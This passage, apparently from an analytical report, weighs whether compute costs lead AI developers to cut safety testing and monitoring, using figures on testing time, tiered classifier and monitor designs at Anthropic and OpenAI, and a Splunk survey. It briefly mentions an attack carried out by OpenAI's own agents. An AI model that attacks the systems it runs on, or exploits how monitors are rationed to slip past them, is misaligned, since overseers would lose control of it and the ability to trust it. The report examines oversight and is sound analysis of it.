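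Both accounts could be true. Suppose a dangerous behavior shows up on average once every 60 days of one team's testing. Six months of testing has a 95% chance of revealing it, and a week has an 11% chance. If ten teams work in parallel for that week, the chance rises to 69%. More people and compute can make up for much of the lost time, but only if the company spends the money and the teams try different things. Adding teams also can't speed up a failure that takes weeks to develop.

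In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay warning that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. About 24 hours later, The Stack reports, OpenAI announced that it would release Astra to selected customers and all paying subscribers within days. The timing suggests that the company didn't see the unsolved problem as a reason to hold Astra back. It doesn't prove that anyone cut a test short, and Pachocki was writing about future scaling, not this release.

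Developers sometimes extend oversight beyond what they planned. OpenAI first planned to host METR on its premises for two days to investigate the Hugging Face incident, then invited the team back twice and covered its API costs. But OpenAI did this after an attack had become public, when a short investigation would have looked bad.

### How much of this comes from the budget

Surveys might show whether companies that use AI agents are saving on evaluation, but the available one doesn't measure this directly. *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco, surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff in ten countries. Some 87% said that monitoring AI was a priority, but 56% couldn't measure things like the quality of a language model's responses. 57% said that their telemetry, the data they collect about how their systems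 run, had cost more than the infrastructure it monitored.

The last figure may not mean that monitoring has become unaffordable. Telemetry includes ordinary logs and performance data, and most of its cost may have nothing to do with judging a model's output. The survey also doesn't establish that the 56% gave up measuring quality to save money, since many may not know how to measure it. Splunk sells the product that is supposed to fix these problems, and Goodfire has a similar interest in its probes. Their complaints about cost may be correct, but they need support from companies that don't sell such products.

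The designs provide a stronger argument for budget pressure. Anthropic had an exchange classifier that read the whole conversation, but put checks that use less compute in front of it instead of running it on everything. OpenAI runs its most compute-intensive investigators only on what earlier stages send them. If compute were free, both companies would have much less reason to ration their strongest checks.

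OpenAI, by contrast, expanded its monitoring when monitoring had become expensive. It accepted an overhead of about 20%, extended the system to customers and decided to pay for it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. The company says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that safety and alignment workloads moved to the new environments first.

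Later decisions also caused delays. OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Anthropic told reporters in August that it saw no need to slow down, according to Constantin. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

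These delays are good evidence that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. They are weaker evidence about evaluation budgets, because a company can postpone a model and still use one small reward model where five would be safer. But the shelved release shows that a test can change an expensive decision, which gives the company a reason to pay for good tests.

Falling prices also make oversight easier to fund, but longer outputs can use up the savings. Anthropic's overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1%, a factor of 24. If the cost of checking a token fell by the same factor while outputs grew from 500 tokens to 200,000, checking each output would still cost about 17 times as much as before. The developer might also earn more per output, and the check would cost much less relative to generation. But a company with a fixed oversight budget would still have to check fewer outputs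 or use less compute on each.

Budgets clearly influence which checks run on everything and which run only when something looks suspicious, but the evidence doesn't show that they make developers cut oversight. The best-documented reduction, in testing time, seems to have come from competition to release models rather than the price of compute. OpenAI's largest documented increase in oversight followed an attack by its own agents and a test result that raised the possibility of critical cyber capabilities. A company that expands monitoring after a shock may keep it up through a year without incidents, or it may move the fifth of its inference compute that monitoring uses to other work. The current arrangements are only a few months old, so there is no record yet of which happens.
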